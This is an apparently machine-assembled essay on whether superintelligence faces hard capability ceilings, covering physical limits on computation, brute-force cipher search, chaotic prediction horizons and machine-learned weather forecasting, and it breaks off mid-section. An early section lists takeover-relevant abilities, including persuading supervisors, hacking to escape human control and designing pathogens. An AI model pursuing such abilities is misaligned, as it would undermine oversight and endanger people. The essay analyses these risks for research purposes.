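# Hard limits on dangerous capabilities: which exist, how firm they are, and what they imply for risk from superintelligence

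## What a capability ceiling is, and which capabilities are in question

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more intelligent than any person. People who worry about such a system mostly worry that it might persuade its operators to help it, break into computers, design a pathogen, or outmanoeuvre everyone who tries to stop it. These abilities need not grow together. If a superintelligence were made more and more intelligent, which of them would keep growing, and which would level off because the task allows nothing better?

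Discussions of the risk often skip the second possibility. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that people tend to assume without argument that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. They define a superintelligence as having unlimited cognitive ability, memory and computing power, subject only to the laws of physics. This definition is useful because any task such a system cannot do is also impossible for every weaker one. By contrast, a better model may easily do a task that today's best model fails.

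### Ceilings, headroom and rate limits

A *ceiling* is a level of performance at a task that no system can exceed, however intelligent. Checkers has one. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) points out that a program can solve the game completely, and that no player can then improve on its play.

*Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance at a task and its ceiling. Chess turned out to have a lot. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares the best chess engine of 2024, with an Elo rating of 3643, with the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882. This 761-point gap gives the engine an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or 98.8%, against Carlsen at his peak. The headroom is at least 761 points, but nobody knows how far perfect play lies above the engine.

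Whether a capability appears to have a ceiling depends on how it is measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI systems that improve their successors, gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. As its percentage of right answers reaches the maximum of 100, its average time between failures goes to infinity. So a measure that grows without limit doesn't prove that a task has no ceiling.

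A *rate limit* is a bound on how fast something can happen, which delays an outcome without forbidding it. Experiments impose such a limit on science because they take time however capable the researcher is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a simple model of the consequences. A researcher, human or machine, chooses from a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r would be productive. With probability β, which represents intelligence, the researcher picks the best one; otherwise the pick is random. The chance of a productive pick is therefore β + (1 − β)r, and one researcher's advantage over another is the ratio of their chances. If r is 0.1, a researcher with β = 0.9 makes progress about 4.8 times as fast as one with β = 0.1. As r approaches zero, the advantage approaches its upper limit of 9, the ratio of the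 two βs.

The time each test takes limits how fast research can go, even for a researcher who chooses tests perfectly. In Luuk's simulations, such a researcher needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. This result depends mostly on the model's assumption that the time per test stays the same however intelligent the researcher is. A more intelligent researcher might think of a quicker test. Luuk also treats purely digital work as the main exception, because tests there are fast.

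Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts this more generally in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking what else a task needs and when that runs out. One such constraint is a rate limit, which is not always reassuring. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a minimum length for each round of AI improvement would rule out infinite growth in finite time, but that even a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of human-only progress into each year.

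A *conjectured bound* is an unproven limit that people believe in because attempts to beat it have failed. One example is the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but Markov (2014) notes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that internet commerce relies on its difficulty.

Finally, a *workaround* is a way to reach the same end without the limited capability. For example, someone who carries an umbrella does not need a forecast of next month's rain, which nobody can make. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made workarounds the main objection to Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, arguing that people cope with weather largely by building things that work in any weather, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball away from the parts of the table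 where its path turns chaotic. A planner of any intelligence can prefer plans that do not depend on unpredictable things.

### Two ways for headroom to be small

Heninger and Johnson distinguish tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly from tasks so hard that the ceiling is low and even a superintelligence would do them badly. Tic-tac-toe is an easy task. Two attentive adults will draw every game, and a superintelligence playing against either of them could only draw too. Their main examples of hard tasks involve chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small measurement errors grow exponentially.

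The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many of the tasks that matter fall into one of these two groups. In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion in 2026, they argue that few real-world tasks resemble chess. In many others, including some that figure in prominent fears about AI, they expect a high *irreducible error*, the part of the error that no use of the available data can remove, and they think people already perform close to that limit. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, has the same suspicion about intelligence in general. He compares making a system smarter to making a ball rounder, where past some point the ball is round enough.

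Smith takes the idea seriously but lists advantages that a machine has without being cleverer than a person. Its owners can run more copies of it, and it can take in far more data at once. It might also pick up regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain, which Smith calls "cloud laws". If such regularities exist, a machine could reduce some of the error that looks irreducible to people, which would be a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

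*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does not contradict them, though it seems to at first. Its working assumption is that AI progress will not stop at the level of the best humans, partly because its authors looked for a principled argument that it would and found none. Even if there is no general barrier at human level, people may be close to the best possible performance on particular tasks.

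Another reply on LessWrong similarly complained that Heninger and Johnson had merged two separate claims. The commenter imagined an AI that matches the output of ten trillion unusually smart people, each working at a hundred times human speed. Such a system would not be omniscient, but it would be so far ahead of humanity that a few low ceilings would hardly matter. This seems right, and it means that ceilings have to be argued for one capability at a time.

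### The capabilities to sort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, listed the "cognitive superpowers" that would most help an AI to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Setting aside self-improvement and money-making, and dividing the rest a little more finely, leaves six abilities, plus the computing power that all of them need:

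- Forecasting: a system that could foresee how governments, markets and rivals will react could plan around them.
- Steering events: a forecast harms nobody until someone can also push events towards a chosen outcome and hold them there against opposition.
- Persuasion: an AI without hands needs people to act for it, and the people who supervise it are the ones it would most need to win over.
- Codebreaking: encryption and digital signatures protect bank transfers, software updates and state secrets, so a general break would expose all of them together.
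- Computer intrusion: in Bostrom's account hacking gives an AI stolen hardware, money and infrastructure, and a way out of human control.
- Biological work: an engineered pathogen could kill on a scale out of all proportion to the number of people who made it, and Luuk notes that catastrophe scenarios typically run through new technology of this sort.
- Raw computation: more of it means faster thinking, larger memory and more copies, whatever the task.

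The reading guide adds that Bostrom's superpowers are relative to the other agents around. A ceiling is absolute, so a low one on forecasting limits how far ahead anyone can get. But a system at that ceiling may still beat opponents somewhat below it, because a modest edge can be enough to win a contest.

### Six fundamental limits

The most convenient list of fundamental limits on any intelligence is a six-row table in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. The report uses "AGI" to mean a system roughly as intelligent as a typical person, and "ASI" to mean one that outperforms large organisations of experts at virtually everything.

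The first group of ceilings comes from physics. The speed of light limits how fast information can travel, and other laws set a minimum energy for erasing a bit, a maximum speed of computation, and a maximum amount of information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. These limits apply mainly to raw computation.

The second row is real time. An experiment that nobody can simulate precisely enough has to run at the pace of the process it studies. Genewein and colleagues give the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples. This is a rate limit, and it applies directly to biological work.

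Physical manipulation, the third capability, is subject to both kinds of limit. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but cannot be built with finite space and energy, which is a true ceiling. Arrangements that can be built still require time, energy and materials.

The fourth row covers ignorance, observability and controllability. Every agent has incomplete knowledge and instruments of finite precision, which limit what it can predict and control. This row includes forecasting, steering and, to some extent, persuasion. Heninger and Johnson suggest that a person whose reactions are inherently unpredictable is harder to manipulate.

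The fifth, complexity theory, classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. Codebreaking is the obvious example, since a cipher's designers hope that breaking it will take impossibly long.

The last row is logic. The best-known result is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system capable of arithmetic can prove or refute every statement it can express (Ganguly 2025, *Dual Computational Horizons*). Alan Turing proved a companion result, that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Results like these apply to anyone who hunts for flaws in software, attacker or defender, but they are less restrictive than one might expect. Markov remarks that programmers reviewing code, and teachers marking it, routinely determine whether particular programs stop.

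Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict from the six limits in the table whether a specific capability is possible. They give the examples of curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate, and the table does not establish whether any of these is possible.

Provably perfect chess would require searching a game tree too large for even very advanced computers, so a superintelligence will not play perfect chess. It will still beat everyone, because heuristics and approximations give very strong play with a tiny fraction of the computation. Ruling out a dangerous capability therefore requires showing both that the problem is hard and that no good approximation exists. The second has been shown for some problems. Markov gives the example of finding the largest group in a network whose members are all connected to one another, where even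 an accurate approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer. By contrast, a good approximation to the shortest round trip through points on a map can be found quickly. For most capabilities of practical interest, no one has a result of either kind, and Genewein and colleagues suspect that often the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find it and run it.

### How much weight a limit can bear

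Limits also differ in how they might fail, which affects how much we should rely on them. Markov, a specialist in chip design, reviewed the known limits on computing and found that many were either loose or could be circumvented. For example, diffraction prevents a lens from focusing light to an arbitrarily small spot. For the 193-nanometre lasers that chipmakers used, the standard formula implied a smallest feature of about 69 nanometres, yet manufacturers used those same lasers to make chips at the 45-, 22- and eventually 14-nanometre generations. They lit the pattern from an angle and distorted it so that the blur would bring it back to the intended shape. The law of diffraction still held, but the prediction about chips drawn from it was wrong.

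Other physical limits are real but too distant to matter soon. Markov cites calculations from basic physics under which chips could keep improving steadily for another 150 or 600 years.

A theorem is firmer than an engineering forecast, but only if its premises hold. A problem that is provably hard in the worst case can still be quick to solve in nearly every case that comes up. A bound on what anyone can infer from a dataset changes when someone collects more data.

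Conjectured bounds are weaker because the evidence for them is a record of failed attempts to refute them, and until recently people made nearly all of those attempts. That record is a poor guide to what a superintelligence much better at mathematics would find. The most famous conjecture of this type is that P ≠ NP, and Markov reports that the computer scientist Donald Knuth thinks its being false would contradict nothing now known. Genewein and colleagues' list of what AI systems had produced by 2026 includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems.

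Experimental plateaus need the most careful interpretation. When researchers find that an ability stops improving as models grow, they have tested particular models, prompts and participants over a particular period. The plateau may reflect a real ceiling, but it may equally reflect a short conversation, a task that people already do well, or a training method that has stopped producing gains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several factors that could stall AI progress well below any limit of intelligence itself, including the type of hardware, the type of algorithm and the supply of training data. From the outside, such a stall looks the same as a ceiling until someone builds a different system.

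## Physical limits on computing

Physical laws are the firmest kind of limit. Four of them constrain raw computation, and their formulas show how far today's machines are from those limits.

### Energy, speed, storage and delay

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

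Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. In an isolated physical system, two different starting states never lead to the same final state. But erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1. The difference between the two starting states must remain somewhere, and it ends up in the untracked motion of molecules, which is heat. An operation that loses no information, such as turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has no minimum energy requirement.

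In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann argued that matter of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10^50. Lloyd notes that critics faulted the argument for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. A later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gives a similar limit on better grounds. A system with average energy E needs at least h/(4E) seconds to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, so it can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. Lloyd applies this to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that can use all of its mass as energy, and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total rate unchanged.

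The Bekenstein bound limits storage in a sphere of radius R containing energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 10^42 bits. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram turned entirely into radiation in that volume is much lower, about 2 × 10^31 bits. Storing one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter would give about 10^25 bits. By comparison, NVIDIA, the AI chipmaker, lists 12 petabytes of memory, or about 10^17 bits, on the processors of a 100-megawatt data centre.

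The last limit is delay. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022. At light speed, a signal takes about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter, or nearly 80 million of those cycles. A planet-sized computer could do an enormous number of separate jobs at once, but it would be slow at any calculation in which each step needs results from the far side.

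### How far current hardware is from the energy limit

NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre, which uses its 2026 Rubin chips, performs at peak 1.6 × 10^20 arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.4 × 10^21 on 4-bit numbers. Dividing the power by these rates gives about 6 × 10^−13 joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 200 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit, and about 7 × 10^−14 joules for a 4-bit operation, roughly 25 million times that minimum.

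Part of this gap exists because Landauer's minimum is for erasing a single bit, while even a 4-bit multiplication switches dozens of transistors. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, estimates that a single logic gate dissipates between a thousand and a million times Landauer's minimum each time it switches.

Conventional chips will not close most of the gap. Ho and colleagues added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them, using the lowest values they thought achievable for each. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, and the wires often use more energy than the transistors. Their central estimate for the best possible conventional chip is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way. This is about 340 times better than NVIDIA's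 2026 figure. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the current rate of improvement at roughly 40% a year, and at that rate chips would reach the estimate in about 17 years.

Such engineering estimates deserve some suspicion. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article on brain-inspired hardware, puts the minimum energy for conventional chips at about 10^−13 joules per operation. NVIDIA's peak figure for 4-bit arithmetic is already below that, although much depends on what counts as an operation.

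Physics also prevents a useful computer from running at Landauer's bound. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, by Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, calls the bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". A real computer has to finish in a limited time, repeat its steps at intervals set by a clock, and work through separate parts that each see only some of the data. Each of these requirements unavoidably increases the energy used, and the extra energy needed for speed rises as the time allowed gets shorter. Some natural systems still come close to the bound. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that read genetic instructions to build proteins, decode those instructions using energy within about ten times the bound.

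The brain runs on about 20 watts, but its efficiency is harder to estimate because researchers disagree about what its basic operation is. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired engineering, counts signals arriving at synapses, the connections between neurons, and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. By that count, the brain is about as efficient as the newest chips. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses estimates that count more of the processing inside each neuron and gets 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion operations per joule.

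| | Joules per operation | Multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 16-bit (NVIDIA) | 6 × 10^−13 | 200 million |
| Rubin data centre, 4-bit (NVIDIA) | 7 × 10^−14 | 25 million |
| Best conventional chip, 4-bit (Ho and colleagues) | 2 × 10^−16 | 70,000 |
| Brain, counting synaptic signals (*More than MACs*) | 3 × 10^−14 to 3 × 10^−13 | 10 million to 100 million |
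| Brain, broader counts (Sharma) | 2 × 10^−16 to 2 × 10^−14 | 70,000 to 7 million |

One estimate is very different from these. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* models the brain as erasing an old electrical waveform whenever new inputs arrive, and concludes that it uses only 1.26 times its Landauer limit. This would require the brain to erase at least a million bits for every synaptic signal counted in *More than MACs*, which seems very unlikely. Wolpert and colleagues treat it as a puzzle that even biological computers use so much more energy than the bound requires.

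Whichever count is right, the brain supports human-level thought on 20 watts, and the world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. Sharma calculates that if all of that power went to computing at a realistic 2026 efficiency, it would match the processing rate of about two billion brains, give or take a factor of ten. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thinks that physics probably forbids infinite computation in finite time, but that today's computers are so far from the limits that this hardly matters for what a society of machines could become.

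### Trying every key

Physical limits are more informative when a task requires a known, enormous number of steps. The standard example is breaking a cipher by brute force, which means trying every possible key until one decrypts the message. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, and common ciphers use keys of 128 or 256 bits.

If trying a key took only the energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, then trying all 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys would take about 10^18 joules. That is about 270 terawatt-hours, roughly two thirds of what the world's data centres used in 2024 and under one percent of the electricity the world uses in a year. On this calculation alone, a determined government could supply the energy.

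For a 256-bit key the same calculation gives about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so it would need nearly 3 × 10^22 years to supply that energy, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. On average the search finds the right key halfway through, which halves the energy needed. Running the computer in deep space, at about 3 kelvins, would reduce it another hundredfold, but the search would still be impractical.

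A real trial takes far more energy than a one-bit operation, because the computer has to run the whole cipher. A generously low estimate is 10,000 gate switches per trial. At 10^−16 joules per switch, the lowest figure Ho and colleagues list for present-day gates, trying every 128-bit key would use as much energy as the world consumes in over 500,000 years. At the lowest switching energy they consider possible for such chips, it would still take about 165 years of world consumption.

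The two keys are therefore safe for different reasons. Landauer's bound rules out brute force on the 256-bit key for any machine that erases even one bit per trial. The bound allows brute force on the 128-bit key, which is safe only because real computers use much more energy than the minimum, and their energy use could fall.

### Reversible and quantum computers

A machine might avoid erasing a bit per trial. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. A reversible key search would run the cipher forwards, record whether the key worked, and then run the cipher backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around Landauer's limit and says it has no known fundamental minimum energy. Engineers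 have built small reversible circuits, and a 2012 processor cut its energy use by 24% by using a related technique in its clock.

This makes the certainty about 256-bit keys conditional, although the condition is very hard to avoid. Lloyd points out that every real computer makes errors, and that correcting them means erasing bits. To complete the search using one year of the Sun's energy output, a room-temperature machine could erase only one bit for every 3 × 10^22 keys it tried. If each key takes 10,000 steps, the machine would have to make fewer than one error in 10^26 steps.

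The speed limit provides less protection than one might expect. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need about 7 × 10^18 years to perform 2^256 operations, but an Earth's mass of these laptops would need only 36 seconds. Heat is again the obstacle. Lloyd calculates that even with an error rate of one in ten billion, one laptop would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

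Quantum computers reduce the number of steps instead. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that searches N possible keys in about 0.79 × √N steps, where an ordinary search needs N/2 on average. The computer starts in a superposition that gives every key the same amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of measuring that key. Each step reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. This increases the right key's amplitude slightly each time, until a measurement almost certainly returns that key.

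Grover's algorithm effectively halves the length of a key. Finding a 128-bit key takes about 1.4 × 10^19 steps, which a quantum computer performing a billion steps per second would finish in about 460 years. Each step includes a full run of the cipher, so this speed is far beyond any quantum computer yet built. The steps must run in sequence, so extra machines help less than they do in an ordinary search. A million machines dividing the keys among them would finish only a thousand times sooner.

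The 256-bit key still takes about 2.7 × 10^38 steps. Quantum operations are reversible, so Landauer's bound doesn't apply to them except in error correction, but signal delay does limit their speed. Light takes about 3 picoseconds to cross one millimetre, so if each step requires a signal to cross a processor of that size, the search would take about 3 × 10^19 years. A trillion such processors would only shorten it to 3 × 10^13 years.

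Later work proved that no quantum algorithm can beat Grover's by more than a small constant factor when the only way to learn anything about a key is to try it.

### Better methods than brute force

Real ciphers may not satisfy that condition, since an attacker can study how the cipher works. If a flaw revealed half of a 256-bit key, only 2^128 possibilities would remain, and the minimum energy for an ordinary search would fall from 3 × 10^22 years of sunlight to 270 terawatt-hours. No physical law rules out such a flaw, and whether one exists depends on the cipher's mathematics. Many successful attacks also don't involve breaking the cipher.

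The same is true of the other capabilities. Genewein and colleagues observe that, as in chess, advances have come from cleverer search rather than brute force. They estimate that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year, with better hardware contributing a factor of about 1.5, greater spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. Physics will eventually stop the growth in hardware efficiency, and it limits how much computing any amount of money can buy. But better algorithms, the largest of the three factors, reduce the number of operations a task needs, and a limit on the efficiency of each operation does not set a minimum for that number.

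## How far ahead chaotic systems can be predicted

A forecast of a chaotic system can fail even when the calculation is easy, because nobody can measure the system's starting state precisely enough. This limit differs from the one that protects a strong cipher, where trying every key takes too many steps.

In a chaotic system such as the weather, the exact present determines the exact future, but a good approximation of the present gives a good approximation of the future only for a while. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this idea famous. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), he studied a simplified model of a fluid with no randomness in its equations, and found that slightly different starting states could still evolve into considerably different ones.

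### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error δ₀. In a chaotic system the error after time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the rate at which small errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time at which this happens:

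T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If Δ is the error from guessing the system's long-run average, then T is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no better than that guess.

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the horizon T. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. To double the horizon, a forecaster has to square the ratio Δ/δ₀, for example by reducing the measurement error from a hundredth of the tolerated error to a ten-thousandth.

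The system determines λ and the purpose of the forecast determines Δ, so a more intelligent forecaster can change neither. It can reduce δ₀ by designing better instruments or inferring more from existing ones, and it can write more accurate equations, which reduces the error that the model adds to the measurement error. But the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as δ₀ shrinks.

The formula is an idealisation. Errors stop growing exponentially once they are large, and λ is an average of growth rates that vary with the starting state.

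### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works through an example that uses only simple geometry. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle on a flat table, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A ball bounces among them without losing speed, and a player wants to keep it there as long as possible.

Consider two almost identical shots that approach a disk in parallel, a tiny distance db apart. If a shot's line passes the disk's centre at distance b, the ball strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two shots therefore strike at angles that differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). A bounce turns the ball through 2θ, so the two paths leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. They travel at least L before the next disk, by which time the distance between them is at least

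2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db.

So each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and λ is at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Twelve bounces multiply the error by at least 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. By then one shot could hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it.

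If the tolerated error is 2 centimetres, locating the ball to a tenth of a millimetre with a camera makes it possible to predict about 3 bounces. Atomic precision is a million times better and allows about 12. Each tenfold improvement adds only about 1.4 bounces.

Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision that physics allows, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing an object's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. This limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball, the principle alone would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although no one could machine or measure a steel ball that finely. But the conclusion barely changes, because ten million times the precision would extend the prediction horizon only from 12 bounces to about 22.

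### Why the weather may have a fixed horizon

In pinball, a better measurement always allows a longer forecast, even if the improvement needed is enormous. In 1969 Lorenz argued that for the atmosphere, there is a point beyond which reducing the starting error further would not extend the forecast at all.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why measuring finer detail extends weather forecasts by less and less. Errors in forecasting a low-pressure system, about 1,000 kilometres across, double roughly every three days. If all errors grew at that rate, each tenfold improvement in measurement would add ten days to the forecast. But errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies around them faster still. Errors at each size also spread to larger sizes. Measuring finer detail therefore means tracking things that become unpredictable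 sooner.

Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts accurately for seven days. Suppose its owners halve the width of the boxes, and errors in the newly visible detail grow twice as fast. The forecast improves by only half as much as before, or 3.5 days. Halving again adds 1.75 days. The total after endless halvings is

(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 = 14 days.

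An infinitely detailed model would only double the original range.

This sum is finite because small motions change much faster than large ones. How much faster depends on how the wind's energy is divided among motions of different sizes. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy half the size turns over in about 63% of the time, so each halving adds less prediction time than the one before and the sum converges. If small motions held much less energy, each halving would add the same amount of time and there would be no limit. The real atmosphere has both patterns. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) notes that in observed winds, energy falls steeply as motions get smaller, down to scales of around 400 kilometres, and more gradually below that.

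Palmer adds that nobody knows whether the equations of fluid flow have this property, and that the question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. Lorenz's fixed horizon is therefore a *conjectured bound*, supported by detailed simulations and a record of failed attempts to beat it.

### Where two weeks came from

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, not to Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolated the limit from that rate.

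Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reached a similar answer by including small-scale motions. Errors in the smallest motions grow to their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind at larger scales. Those errors then double every three days, as if they had been there from the start. Lorenz concluded that the absolute limit for predicting day-to-day weather is "a few weeks".

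Later estimates are not much longer. Vonich and Hakim's review includes a 2019 calculation that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts at middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to represent storm clouds, errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the random error, extended forecast skill to about 23 days. The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions of a useful forecast.

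Today's forecasts have not reached the fixed limit. Selz and Craig ran a conventional physics-based model, ICON, with starting errors ranging from today's level down to a thousandth of it. As they reduced the errors to about a tenth, the horizon lengthened as the formula predicts. Further reductions helped less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days by their criterion. So measurements could improve about tenfold before the butterfly effect, their term for this fast growth from tiny errors, became the main obstacle. Durran and Gingrich (2014) also suggested that forecasts are often limited by large-scale errors, which better observation can reduce.

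The history of forecasting fits this logarithmic relationship. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range forecasting skill appears to have improved linearly, and guess that this is because computing power grew exponentially while the problem became exponentially harder. They also report that after about ten days, a simulation does worse than a guess from local climate records. Unless the limit is much later than these simulations suggest, daily weather forecasts can be extended by a matter of days.

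### Machine-learned weather models

A machine-learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. Feeding the prediction back in produces a longer forecast. The training data usually come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of about 40 years of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

The success of these models is a reason to be cautious about arguments for limits. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed forecasters would find a past day resembling the present one and copy what happened next. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how weather changes, and 40 years of records were enough for them to beat the best physics-based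 models on many measures. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks outperform those models in forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Most of this progress is within the old horizon. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) reports that the new models achieved in a few years what had taken decades, but finds it unclear whether the gains extend to extreme heat two weeks ahead. Beyond two weeks, according to *S2S-JEPA* (2026), forecasts tend to drift towards smooth, blurred maps that are barely better than predicting the average climate.

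#### The 30-day result

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, and 732 starting times throughout 2020. For each starting time, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then longer and longer periods.

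The changes to the starting state were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. They cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 cases, with more precise arithmetic and a fitting period of 32 days, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present them as an existence proof. They argue that if some starting state produces an accurate month-long forecast, then the atmosphere is probably predictable at least that far ahead at large scales, and the fast growth of small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

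The alternative explanation is that the adjustments were compensating for GraphCast's own mistakes. A real correction to the measured atmosphere should help any good model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather takes in fewer variables and uses a different grid, which explains some of this large gap but probably not all of it.

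Vonich and Hakim's own later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened the case further. They left the starting state alone and adjusted the network instead, again using knowledge of the outcome. Over 36 starting dates in 2017, a correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers also cut the ten-day error by 86%, and one with only 1,536 cut it by 71%. If adjusting the model reduces the error as much as adjusting the starting state, a good fit can't show which of the two was wrong.

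Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, the changes reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 31%, compared with 79% without it, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. The part of GraphCast's original gain that looks like a real correction to the estimated state of the atmosphere is therefore much smaller than 79%. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that possible overfitting makes them less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

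#### The missing butterfly effect

Another way to test these models is to introduce a tiny error and see how it grows. Selz and Craig did this with Pangu-Weather in 2023 and extended the test to six machine-learned models in 2026. They started each model from several versions of the same day's weather, which differed by a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In ICON, a physics-based model, the differences grew very fast in areas of storms and heavy rain, then spread to larger scales.

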